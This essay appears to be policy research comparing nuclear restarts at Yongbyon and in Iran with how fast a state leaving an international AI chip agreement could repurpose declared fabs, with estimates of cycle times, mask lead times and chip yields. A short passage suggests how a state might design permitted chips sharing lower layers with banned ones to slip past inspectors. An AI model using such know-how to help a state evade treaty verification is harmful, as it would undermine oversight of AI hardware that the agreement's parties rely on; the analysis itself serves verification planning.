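# Why restarting nuclear sites differs from repurposing commercial chip fabs

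## What a nuclear restart and a fab conversion involve

The largest AI systems run on specialised computer chips, nearly all of which are made in a handful of factories. Several proposals for international agreements on AI therefore focus on controlling these chips. The parties would report their chip factories and data centres to an inspectorate, accept limits on what those sites make or run, and allow inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines such a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has limited the spread of the bomb since 1970.

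Suppose an agreement of this kind is in force and one state withdraws. Its chip factories, or fabs, are declared facilities, meaning their owner has reported them to the inspectors, so everyone knows where they are and roughly what they can do. But once the inspectors have left, the state can use the fabs to make AI chips that nobody counts. How quickly it could do this matters a great deal to the governments still in the agreement. People who think about AI treaties usually compare this situation to North Korea and Iran, which both brought nuclear sites back into use after agreements had halted or limited them. Whether that comparison makes a chip breakout look faster or slower than it would be is an open question. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison, so most of the argument has to draw on writing about related subjects.

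### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, for one bomb. The threshold is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) quotes the common understanding of the term as about the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type weapon. This is a rule of thumb, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that experienced weapon states need less, while a beginner may need more because some material is wasted in manufacture.

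Breakout time matters to other governments because it is how long they have to act. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute describes breakout as a fait accompli, a weapons capability that a state reaches before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. Ploughshares' *Breakout* says the period should be long enough for others to detect the effort and organise a strong response. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the estimate was about twelve months. Supporters called that a useful buffer, and critics complained that it was too short. Both had a point, since whether a year is enough depends on how quickly other governments can notice, agree and act.

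Nuclear breakout time covers only the production of enough material for a bomb. A state with 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium still has to turn it into metal, shape the core, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that this work would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the whole path to a bomb at about two years.

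Writers on AI agreements use "breakout" more loosely. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants AI development halted until it can proceed safely. Their breakout time runs from when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence, an AI well beyond people at every cognitive task, to when it succeeds. This depends on research, training runs and luck as well as hardware. A comparison with reactors needs a narrower measure, the time from deciding to leave or break the agreement to having a stated quantity of working AI chips.

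Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. Chips have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity used for nuclear material. The draft treaty requires inspection of any cluster above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but this threshold is meant to catch small violations early. Scher and colleagues say that frontier AI development takes thousands of chips. The two timelines also end at different stages. The nuclear timeline ends before anyone assembles a bomb, whereas a count of working chips includes assembly, so the test is stricter for chips.

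### Two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly in gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders linked in chains. Fuel for power stations usually contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium at least 90 per cent. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the same equipment can produce either, depending on how the operator runs it.

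Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early, so a state with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done most of the work. Using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, Henderson calculates that a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 170 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) if the operator starts from natural uranium, 63 from material at 3.67 per cent, and only 18 from material just under 20 per cent. A plant with a capacity of 6,000 units a year could in theory produce a significant quantity every month from material just under 20 per cent, though Henderson adds that this assumes perfect performance, which is unlikely.

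In the plutonium route, a reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. The operator later removes the spent fuel, lets it cool, and dissolves it in a chemical plant that separates out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. A country doing all of this itself needs a fuel fabrication plant, a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Arms Control Association's *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear* lists all three at North Korea's Yongbyon complex, which had a 5-megawatt reactor.

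An agreement can freeze such a plant or disable it. In a freeze, the operator switches the plant off but leaves it intact, and inspectors monitor it. They can use seals, which are tamper-evident tags on doors, valves and containers. Someone with a bolt cutter could get past a seal, but inspectors would see that it had been broken. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA's own count of more than 23,000 seals in place. Disabling a plant means removing or damaging parts of it so that it cannot run again until it is repaired.

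At Yongbyon in 2007, North Korea shut down and sealed the key facilities on 15 July under IAEA monitoring, and its workers then began to disable them under American technical supervision, according to a trip report by the metallurgist Siegfried Hecker on the Nautilus Institute's website (2008). The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* mentioned drilling holes or pouring concrete as possible ways to disable them, but much of what the parties agreed on was less destructive. Hecker's list of twelve actions, which Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008) reprints, begins with the removal of three dissolver tanks, seven conversion furnaces and eight lathes from the fuel plant, all of which went into storage. The chief American envoy, Christopher Hill, said restarting the reactor would take North Korea at least a year, as the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported,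 and Washington hoped to have the whole facility dismantled later.

Whether disablement achieved more than an ordinary freeze was already disputed at the time. Quinones (2007), in *Bush’s “Disablement” verse Clinton’s “Freeze” of North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities*, compared it with the 1994 freeze, which he had observed as a State Department officer living at the complex for almost six months in 1995. A restart means bringing a frozen or partly disabled site back into operation. How long that takes depends heavily on whether the missing parts were stored or scrapped.

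### From blank wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, which the fab buys from a specialist supplier. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer of the chip. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new material on top. The fab repeats this process for each layer, which takes hundreds of steps in total. The time from the first step to the last, called the cycle time, is months for advanced chips. Each set of masks works for only one design, so a fab that changes its product needs new masks, although it can often keep its machines.

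How many of its tools a converted fab can keep depends on the process node, which is the generation of manufacturing technology, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". Each node has its own recipe and tools, so operators cannot make a 5 nm chip on a 28 nm line by changing the masks. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of the 5 nm process at the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC, and that probably only two or three plants could run it. Advanced nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

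A fab also needs consumables and field service. Consumables are materials it uses up and must keep buying, such as photoresist, gases and blank wafers. Field service is the maintenance, spare parts and software support that the toolmakers' staff provide for the machines in the fab.

At the end of the production line, the wafer carries many copies of the processor, which a saw cuts apart into separate dies. An AI processor needs a lot of data close by, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. HBM comes from different factories, and two or three companies dominate its production. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and HBM stacks into one working unit. After testing, the finished chips go onto boards and into servers, commonly eight H100s to a server, with power supplies, cooling and network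 links. Two such servers, with sixteen H100s in total, hold 1,280 gigabytes of HBM.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, counts only a handful of players worldwide at each stage of this chain: fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers and EUV suppliers. It also judges that secret fabs cannot currently produce frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex to build unseen. If that is right, a state that breaks out of an agreement will have to rely mainly on the fabs it has already declared.

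### What an agreement could do with a fab

Scher and colleagues would let fabs keep running under inspection. Under Article VI of their draft, a technical body monitors production from fabrication onwards, including HBM, testing, packaging and assembly, and tracks each new AI chip until it is in a declared data centre. If inspectors cannot do this, production of AI chips stops. The idea builds on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for hidden data centres. Fabs could still make other advanced chips, such as those for smartphones. Scher and colleagues believe inspectors could distinguish these from current AI chips, which have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

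The same article addresses breakout by allowing the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, to cap the yearly output of AI chips. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Its stated purpose is to keep any party from building up spare capacity that would help it after it withdraws.

If a fab was making AI chips under a quota when the state withdrew, nothing inside the building needs to change. The state sends the chips somewhere else and perhaps makes more of them. If the fab was making phone processors, the operator has to repurpose it, which means switching a running factory from permitted products to restricted ones. That takes new masks, possibly changes to the process, and a source of HBM and packaging. Scher and colleagues mention a fallback that would ban all new AI chips and have inspectors check that fabs make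 only other things. Under that ban, a departing state would have to repurpose any fab it wanted to use for AI chips.

A different plan is to switch the fabs off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in the production of new AI hardware. It rates the readiness of "verifiably shut down fabs" as high, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way, because rivals could check by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. Inspecting a fab that is still working is rated only medium. All three authors also signed the MIRI draft, so the two plans are alternatives within one school of thought. The paper speaks of deactivating the fabs, which could mean keeping the air filters running and the machines warm, or letting the gases, service contracts and staff go. A fab kept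 in the first state would presumably still draw a fair amount of electricity, making checks from outside less conclusive, and it would surely come back sooner.

The third possibility is to dismantle the fabs. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has called for governments to agree to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, and to compensate the companies. Scher and colleagues consider a version of this idea and agree that, with the chips and the supply chain gone, a country might need "a decade or more" to build what it lacked. They doubt that this delay is worth losing all the permitted uses of AI. Yet their own text requires something similar of a state that leaves. During the notice period, the state would have to give up its chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable. A government that is leaving in order to break out would have strong reason to ignore that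 clause.

Only a shut-down fab resembles a frozen reactor, because both are complete plants that sit idle under outside monitoring until their owners restart them. A fab that runs under inspection is more like an enrichment plant that lawfully makes reactor fuel but could go on to enrich uranium to weapons grade. Its operator doesn't have to restart anything, only change what the machines do. The owner of a dismantled fab is in roughly the same position as a country that has not yet built any nuclear plant. Applied directly, the Yongbyon precedent therefore fits a moratorium like the one Barnett and colleagues describe, but it fits the MIRI draft poorly because that draft would keep the fabs running.

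### Four claimed differences

Fabs may differ from frozen nuclear sites in four ways besides the condition of the plant. These are inferences from the literature on AI agreements and on nuclear breakout, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Civilian demand can keep a fab in continuous operation. If phone and car makers keep buying its chips, its machines stay tuned, its staff stay in practice and its suppliers keep delivering, whereas the crew of a frozen reactor has to resume work after a shutdown. This would make converting a fab faster than restarting a reactor, unless the agreement shuts the fab.

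A frozen nuclear site often has a sealed stockpile next to it, such as spent fuel that already contains plutonium. An operator who removes the seals can start partway through the process. Unless one counts the finished AI chips already in monitored data centres, a fab seems to have nothing comparable beyond some unfinished wafers, so producing chips would take longer.

A fab is also harder to keep running because it depends on foreign servicing and consumables. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* lists wafers, chip-design software, EUV machines and advanced optics among the chokepoints, and no single country supplies them all. If a state breaks an AI agreement, foreign engineers and deliveries may stop coming when the inspections end. A small reactor needs much less from abroad once it is built and fuelled.

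Even if every die on a wafer works, someone still has to add HBM, package the parts and build the servers before the chips can be used, and a shortage at any of these steps holds up the rest. This too would make the chip route slower than the nuclear one, though part of the gap comes from how the timelines are defined, since nuclear breakout estimates leave out the year or so it takes to make a bomb from the material.

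## How fast frozen nuclear sites came back, and why

Most of what outsiders know about the speed of nuclear restarts comes from North Korea in 2003 and Iran from 2019. North Korea restarted its Yongbyon site after an eight-year shutdown, and the first steps took weeks. Iran had never stopped enriching uranium. In 2019 it abandoned a set of limits, and the first steps took days. The reasons for the speed differ between the two countries. Restarting North Korea's reactor contributed nothing to the first batch of plutonium, which came from fuel used before the 1994 freeze.

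### North Korea's restart

Yongbyon's 5-megawatt reactor ran from 1986 to 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea stopped the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, and halted construction of two larger reactors. In return it received, among other things, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze.

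The spent fuel also stayed at the site. North Korea had unloaded about 8,000 rods from the reactor into a pond next to it. American and North Korean teams packed the rods into 400 steel canisters, finishing in June 2000, and the IAEA fitted the pond with seals and monitoring devices. The rods were now safer to store and easy to monitor, but they still contained their plutonium and were a short drive from the plant that could extract it.

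The agreement collapsed in late 2002. In October the US government said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korean officials later denied. In November the Americans and their partners announced that they would stop the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA, in its *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), that it would lift the freeze the next day.

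The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December and at the fuel pond on the 22nd, then moved on to the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant over the next two days. They told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. By 26 December they had moved around 1,000 fresh fuel rods to it, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). The last inspectors left on 31 December, nineteen days after the letter. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports.

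Accounts of the restart date differ slightly. The Congressional Research Service gives January 2003. In his testimony, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) gives February, the date he heard from the plant's staff when he toured the site with an unofficial American delegation in January 2004. February also fits what the staff had told the inspectors, and it puts the restart seven to eleven weeks after the letter. Hecker saw steam rising from the cooling tower and control-room displays that indicated smooth running, but he could not check how well the reactor had run over the previous year.

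The reactor produced bomb material slowly. Hecker puts its output at about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so the reactor needed about sixteen months to make one, and the fuel then had to cool and be reprocessed. If the pond had held no spent fuel, North Korea could hardly have had a significant quantity before the middle of 2004.

But the pond still held 8,000 old fuel rods. The staff told Hecker that they began reprocessing them in mid-January 2003, before the reactor was running, and finished by the end of June. They worked four six-hour shifts a day and gave the plant's capacity as 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes of fuel would take about 133 days, and the campaign lasted roughly 165, so their figures are at least consistent with each other. Hecker cites an estimate by the analyst David Albright that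 the rods could yield 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or between three and four significant quantities. If output was steady, the first 8 kilograms were ready by late February or early March, less than three months after the letter.

These dates depend on North Korea's claims, which its officials wanted their visitors to believe. Hecker thought they had invited the group partly because Washington seemed to doubt those claims. He looked into the pond, picked a closed canister at random and had it opened, and found no rods in it. In a conference room, his hosts showed him a glass jar containing what they described as 200 grams of plutonium metal. It was slightly warm, fairly heavy and apparently radioactive, which was consistent with plutonium, but he could not confirm that it was plutonium or that it came from the 2003 campaign. North Korea could have moved the rods to another store instead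 of reprocessing them, though Hecker noted that this would have been a serious health hazard. He did conclude that the staff had the plant, equipment and skill to do what they claimed.

### Iran's steps from 2019

The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with a working enrichment industry, within limits. At Natanz, its main plant, Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. It could keep up to 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. At Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain, it could keep 1,044 IR-1s but could not feed uranium into them for fifteen years. At the end of May 2019, the IAEA (2019) still found Natanz within its limits on machines and enrichment.

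The United States had left the deal the year before, and Iran now began to exceed the deal's limits one at a time, starting with the limit on its uranium stock. On 1 July inspectors verified a stock of 205.0 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019), and Iran's foreign minister acknowledged the breach that day (RFE/RL, 2019). On 7 July Iran notified the agency that Natanz would enrich uranium to as much as 5 per cent. The next day the agency's monitors at the plant detected enrichment above 3.67 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

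Fordow took a few days longer. On 5 November Iran asked inspectors to come the next day. When they came, they confirmed that a cylinder of uranium gas had arrived from Natanz and that staff had connected it to the plant. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran's *AEOI Step-4 Actions Regarding JCPOA Commitment Reduction* (2019) lists the remaining preparations: a final vacuum pumping, checks on the centrifuges, valves and control systems, and passivation, which treats the equipment's inner surfaces so they don't react with the gas. Enrichment began on 9 November, four days after Iran's request, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*.

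Iran could restart enrichment at Fordow so quickly because the centrifuges it used were already spinning. Fordow had six cascades, or chains of centrifuges. Two of them had been spinning without uranium since 16 January 2016, the day the deal took effect, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). Iran fed uranium gas into only those two. Of the other four, two stood idle and Iran was due to modify two to make stable isotopes, which are not bomb material.

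In 2019, Iran's stored centrifuges provided spare parts more than extra capacity. The deal let Iran take IR-1s from storage to replace machines that failed, and the IAEA counted 52 such withdrawals in its May report. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, noted 18 more in the following period and thought that most of the 52 had gone towards scaling up enrichment. But all 70 made up less than 2 per cent of the machines at Natanz. The Institute calculated that Iran's larger and more enriched uranium stock had shortened its breakout time by only about half a month. New capacity came later. In November 2020, sixteen months after the first breach, the IAEA (2020) verified that Iran was feeding gas into a cascade of 174 IR-2m centrifuges, a more powerful model, at Natanz.

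Iran moved to 20 per cent enrichment at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60 per cent at Natanz in April. Inspectors confirmed both steps within days of Iran announcing them. The steps came eighteen and twenty-one months after Iran breached the stock limit, but the days each one took to carry out are better evidence of what the plants could do. The delay is poor evidence because Iran presented Fordow as the fourth in a series of steps away from its commitments, and a government using its nuclear programme to bargain has a reason to pause between steps.

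These intervals are also much better established than North Korea's. Inspectors were at the Iranian plants with their own instruments when the changes happened, whereas Hecker arrived at Yongbyon six months after the reprocessing reportedly ended.

### What made the restarts fast

North Korea's speed came mostly from its existing stock of material. Without the rods in the pond, producing the first significant quantity would have taken well over a year from the decision, instead of about three months. Iran had no similar stock in July 2019. Its 205 kilograms of uranium contained at most 7.5 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. The difference came from the terms of the two agreements. The Agreed Framework left several bombs' worth of plutonium on the site under seal, while the 2015 deal kept Iran's stock small. Iran built up a large stock only after it stopped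 observing the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would contain enough uranium-235 for about ten significant quantities. The terms of an AI agreement would likewise determine whether a comparable stock of chips stayed in place.

North Korea also seems to have had some equipment in reserve. Technicians turn separated plutonium into metal in glove boxes, sealed cabinets that let them handle the material safely from outside. The Yongbyon staff told Hecker that they had spent three months installing and preparing boxes that were not there during the IAEA's inspections. Hecker inferred that the boxes had been ready beforehand, and that North Korea had gained experience making plutonium metal before inspections began in 1992. It is unclear whether the installation and preparation overlapped with the reprocessing. If they did not, the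 first metal came some time after the first separated plutonium.

Both countries had kept the people who knew how to run the plants. Iran's operators had been enriching uranium at Natanz throughout the deal. North Korea's operators had not run their reactor for eight years, yet by their account they had the reprocessing plant working around the clock within five weeks of the decision. The director of the centre told Hecker that after another freeze, he and all his staff would have to look for new jobs, which suggests that the first freeze had not dispersed them. Four smaller facilities, including a research reactor, had stayed outside the freeze under ordinary inspection, so some of the specialists probably had other nuclear work in the meantime.

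Domestic supply also helped. The staff told Hecker that North Korea had built the reprocessing plant itself, starting in 1986, and had tested it in 1990 by extracting 60 grams of plutonium. The country had enough finished fuel to load the reactor once more. Foreign shipments of fuel oil did stop, but this did not delay the restart. If anything, it gave North Korea another reason to run the reactor, which had become the local town's main source of heat. Iran supplied Fordow with gas from its own Natanz site.

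None of this helped much where the plant itself was unfinished. The eight-year freeze set the small reactor back a couple of months, but it may have ruined a 50-megawatt reactor on the same site. The staff said the larger reactor had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994. Ten years later Hecker saw cracked concrete, corroded steel and a building open to the weather. He judged that finishing it would now take much more than a year and that some of the structure might be beyond saving. The director was dismayed at its condition. North Korea therefore could not raise its output much above 6 kilograms of plutonium a year without a major construction project.

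### From bomb material to a bomb

When North Korean officials asked Hecker whether he was now convinced that they had a nuclear deterrent, he answered that a deterrent requires at least three abilities: making plutonium metal, designing and building a nuclear device from it, and fitting the device to a delivery system. He had seen good evidence of the first at Yongbyon. He had seen nothing of the other two and had met nobody who could tell him about them.

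North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, three years and three months after the reported end of reprocessing. This is longer than the year or so that former US officials estimated for weapon work, but the test sets only an upper limit on how long the weapon took to build. North Korea may have had a usable device well before it chose to test one, and its officials were already claiming a deterrent in January 2004. The country may have had its first significant quantity of plutonium less than three months after deciding to leave the freeze, and then taken up to three and a half years to turn it into a device that it was willing to test.

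Iran has not tested a weapon and denies wanting one, so its case adds nothing on this point.

### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant to the IAEA, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) told its board, but Iran then ended the arrangement under which they worked. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

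The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 leaves most questions about Iran's nuclear programme open. According to a Persian text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September and October but were refused access everywhere else. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency cannot verify where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, or what has become of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency has no proof that Iran has diverted any of this uranium to weapons, but it cannot rule that out. In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran used to keep its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent.

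Iran's case therefore can't be used to measure restart speed after June 2025. The intervals from 2019 to 2021 are still valid because inspectors recorded them, but they came from intact plants with running machines. Iran would now have to repair or rebuild most of its enrichment capacity, and without inspectors, nobody outside the country could tell when that work began or ended. Its uranium may well have survived. If so, Iran would have a large stock ready for further processing, as North Korea did in early 2003, but North Korea also had a plant in good repair to process it.

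The plant at Isfahan also shows that the IAEA can learn little from a declaration. Iran reported that the plant existed, but seventeen months later the agency did not know its exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

Outsiders have had even less access to North Korea, where no inspectors have worked since 2009. The IAEA follows its programme through satellite images and open sources. It concluded from these that an extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant, begun in mid-September 2026, was externally complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Satellite images can show when the roof and walls of such a building went up, but they are a poor guide to when the centrifuges inside start running.

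### The intervals side by side

The table below counts from the letter of 12 December 2002 for North Korea and from the notice to the IAEA for Iran. Either government may have decided and begun to prepare earlier, so the true times could be somewhat longer. The plutonium figures assume steady output, and those for the stored fuel also assume that North Korea's dates are correct. No row includes turning the material into a weapon.

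| Case | Decision to restart | Restart to first output | First output to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, stored fuel, 2003 | About 5 weeks to the start of reprocessing | No date available | About 6 to 8 weeks, counted from the start of reprocessing |
| North Korea, reactor alone, 2003 | About 7 to 11 weeks | Plutonium builds up in the fuel from the start, but extraction must wait for cooling and reprocessing | About 16 months, plus cooling and reprocessing |
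| Iran, Natanz above 3.67 per cent, July 2019 | 1 day; the plant was already running | Same day | Iran's whole stock at the time held less than a third of one |
| Iran, Fordow, November 2019 | 4 days, with centrifuges already spinning | Probably within a day, going by Natanz | No separate figure; Fordow was making reactor-grade uranium |
| Iran, 60 per cent, from April 2021 | Days from the announcement | Days at most | By June 2025 the stock held enough uranium-235 for about ten, but at 60 per cent, short of weapons grade |

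## The case that a fab would be faster because it never stopped

In 2003, the Yongbyon staff needed about five weeks to start reprocessing and up to eleven to start the reactor, after both plants had been idle for eight years. A fab allowed to keep making phone processors under an agreement would not need to be restarted. Fabs normally run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, as the chipmaker NXP's two fabs in Austin, Texas, do.

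A repurposed fab's new product need not be very different from its old one. Phone processors and AI processors are both logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, and the same process can make both. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) note in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* that even consumer graphics cards require the same equipment and materials as AI chips.

Scher and colleagues say it would be especially concerning if a country joined their draft treaty, built up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrew. AI chips last only a few years, so selling a member some chips does little for its long-term capacity, whereas chipmaking equipment could supply it with chips for many years. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips among members but not for sales of the equipment.

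Because a fab would already be running, chip breakout might be faster than the nuclear precedents suggest. This argument is strongest for the North Korean reactor, which had to be restarted. It is weaker for Natanz, which was already running when Iran changed course, and where enrichment passed the old limit a day after Iran gave notice. No fab could change its output that quickly, because a wafer takes months to get through it.

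### How long a wafer spends in the fab

Because a fab repeats much the same steps for every layer of a chip, engineers estimate cycle time with a simple product:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives both layer counts and days per layer. The article dates from 2017, before 7 nm chips were in mass production, so its layer counts for 7 nm and 5 nm are projections. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told the magazine that fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and that the best take 0.8. An engineer at the chipmaker Microchip, writing on EmbeddedRelated, compared other published figures and estimated 1 to 2 days, with the upper end more likely. Multiplying the layer counts by the days per layer gives these cycle times in days.

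| Process node | Mask layers | At 0.8 days per layer | At 1 day | At 1.5 days | At 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 32–40 | 40–50 | 60–75 | 80–100 |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 48 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 64–68 | 80–85 | 120–128 | 160–170 |
| 5 nm, without EUV | 100 | 80 | 100 | 150 | 200 |

By Leachman's average figures, a 7 nm wafer takes 80 to 128 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave a similar range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes in 2021, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated. The times in the 5 nm row are probably too long, since the fabs that make most AI chips use EUV machines, which can replace several exposures with one. A manager at ASML, which sells these machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could save at least a month at 7 nm.

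Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for a machine to come free. The queues are longest when the fab is full and almost disappear when it is nearly empty. A state in a hurry could therefore start fewer wafers for phone chips and finish its first wafers of AI chips sooner, though the fab would produce fewer wafers overall.

### What is already on the line

A running fab is full of unfinished chips. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives their number, as long as wafers leave the fab at the same rate as they enter it:

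wafers in process = wafer starts per month × cycle time in months

In the Semiconductor Engineering article, the toolmaker KLA-Tencor gives the example of a fab that handles 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in process, so its cycle time is three months. A lot is usually 25 wafers. At that cycle time, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, the size of a model plant that Berkeley researchers use, would have 150,000 wafers on the line.

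If the fab was making phone processors when the state withdrew, none of those 150,000 wafers can become AI chips. The fab makes the transistors first and then the wiring that connects them, so the phone chip's masks have set the position of every transistor before a wafer is halfway through. Changing the masks for the remaining layers would only put an AI chip's wiring on top of a phone chip's transistors. The operator can finish the wafers as phone chips or throw them away, but the AI chips have to start from blank wafers.

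Some companies turn partly processed wafers into different products. Pericom Semiconductor, which EmbeddedRelated quotes, kept a stock of them and could finish them as various chips in as little as five weeks. This worked because Pericom had designed those chips to share their lower layers, which phone and AI processors would not normally do. A government that planned its exit years ahead might commission a permitted chip with the same lower layers as a banned one, though inspectors who could examine the designs would have a fair chance of noticing.

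A fab that was already making AI chips under a quota is much better placed, because its unfinished wafers are AI processors. The first uncounted ones would be finished within days of the inspectors leaving. A fab that makes graphics cards for gamers falls in between. Grunewald and Phenicie note that developers can train AI systems on such cards, although in practice all frontier developers use AI chips.

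Once the first AI wafers emerge, the rest follow at the fab's full rate. If the operator has switched every wafer start to AI chips, the model plant produces 50,000 AI wafers a month from the first month after the wait. Yongbyon's reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, however long it ran. This volume is probably the strongest part of the case for a fast chip breakout, since a fab starts slowly but then produces at an industrial scale that North Korea never had.

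### Switching products on the same process

A fab is easiest to convert when it already runs the right process node and only has to change its product. The operator then needs a design, a set of masks and blank wafers.

Designing a processor is a large project, but engineers do it on computers, away from the fab. A state could finish a design before it withdrew, or reuse one from before the agreement. Design skill also seems to last. In 2020, the United States cut off HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, from the leading foreign fabs. Three years later, Huawei sold a phone with a new HiSilicon processor. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the processor at least equal to the best Western designs of the 7 nm era. Industry officials thought HiSilicon had most likely used pirated American design software.

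Masks cost little by a government's standards. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts a full set for a 7 nm chip at more than $10 million. In a survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering, mask makers expected each mask at 10 nm or 7 nm to take about nine and a half days to make and deliver. A 7 nm chip needs 80 or more masks, but the fab can start when the first few arrive. The slowest step in making a mask is writing the pattern, which took about 30 hours on older machines and takes about 10 on newer multi-beam machines. A wafer needs 24 to 36 hours per layer, so even one of the newer machines could write masks faster than the fab would need them.

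The operator then loads the masks and starts blank wafers. If the design is ready, the first masks take about ten days and the wafers spend 80 to 128 days in the fab, so finished wafers come out after three to four and a half months. The Semiconductor Industry Association allows up to six more weeks for assembly, packaging and testing. The first working AI chips would therefore appear roughly four to six months after the masks were ordered, assuming HBM was available. This is slower than North Korea's stored fuel, which may have yielded a significant quantity in under three months, but much faster than its reactor, which needed about sixteen months of running to produce the same amount.

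The number of working chips is harder to predict. AI processors are much larger than phone processors, and a larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. In the simplest textbook model, the share of dies that work is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. With one fatal defect per 10 square centimetres, about 90 per cent of 1-square-centimetre dies will work, but only about 45 per cent of 8-square-centimetre dies. A line that does very well with phone chips might therefore waste more than half its AI processors. The state would get fewer chips, but the first ones would still arrive on time.

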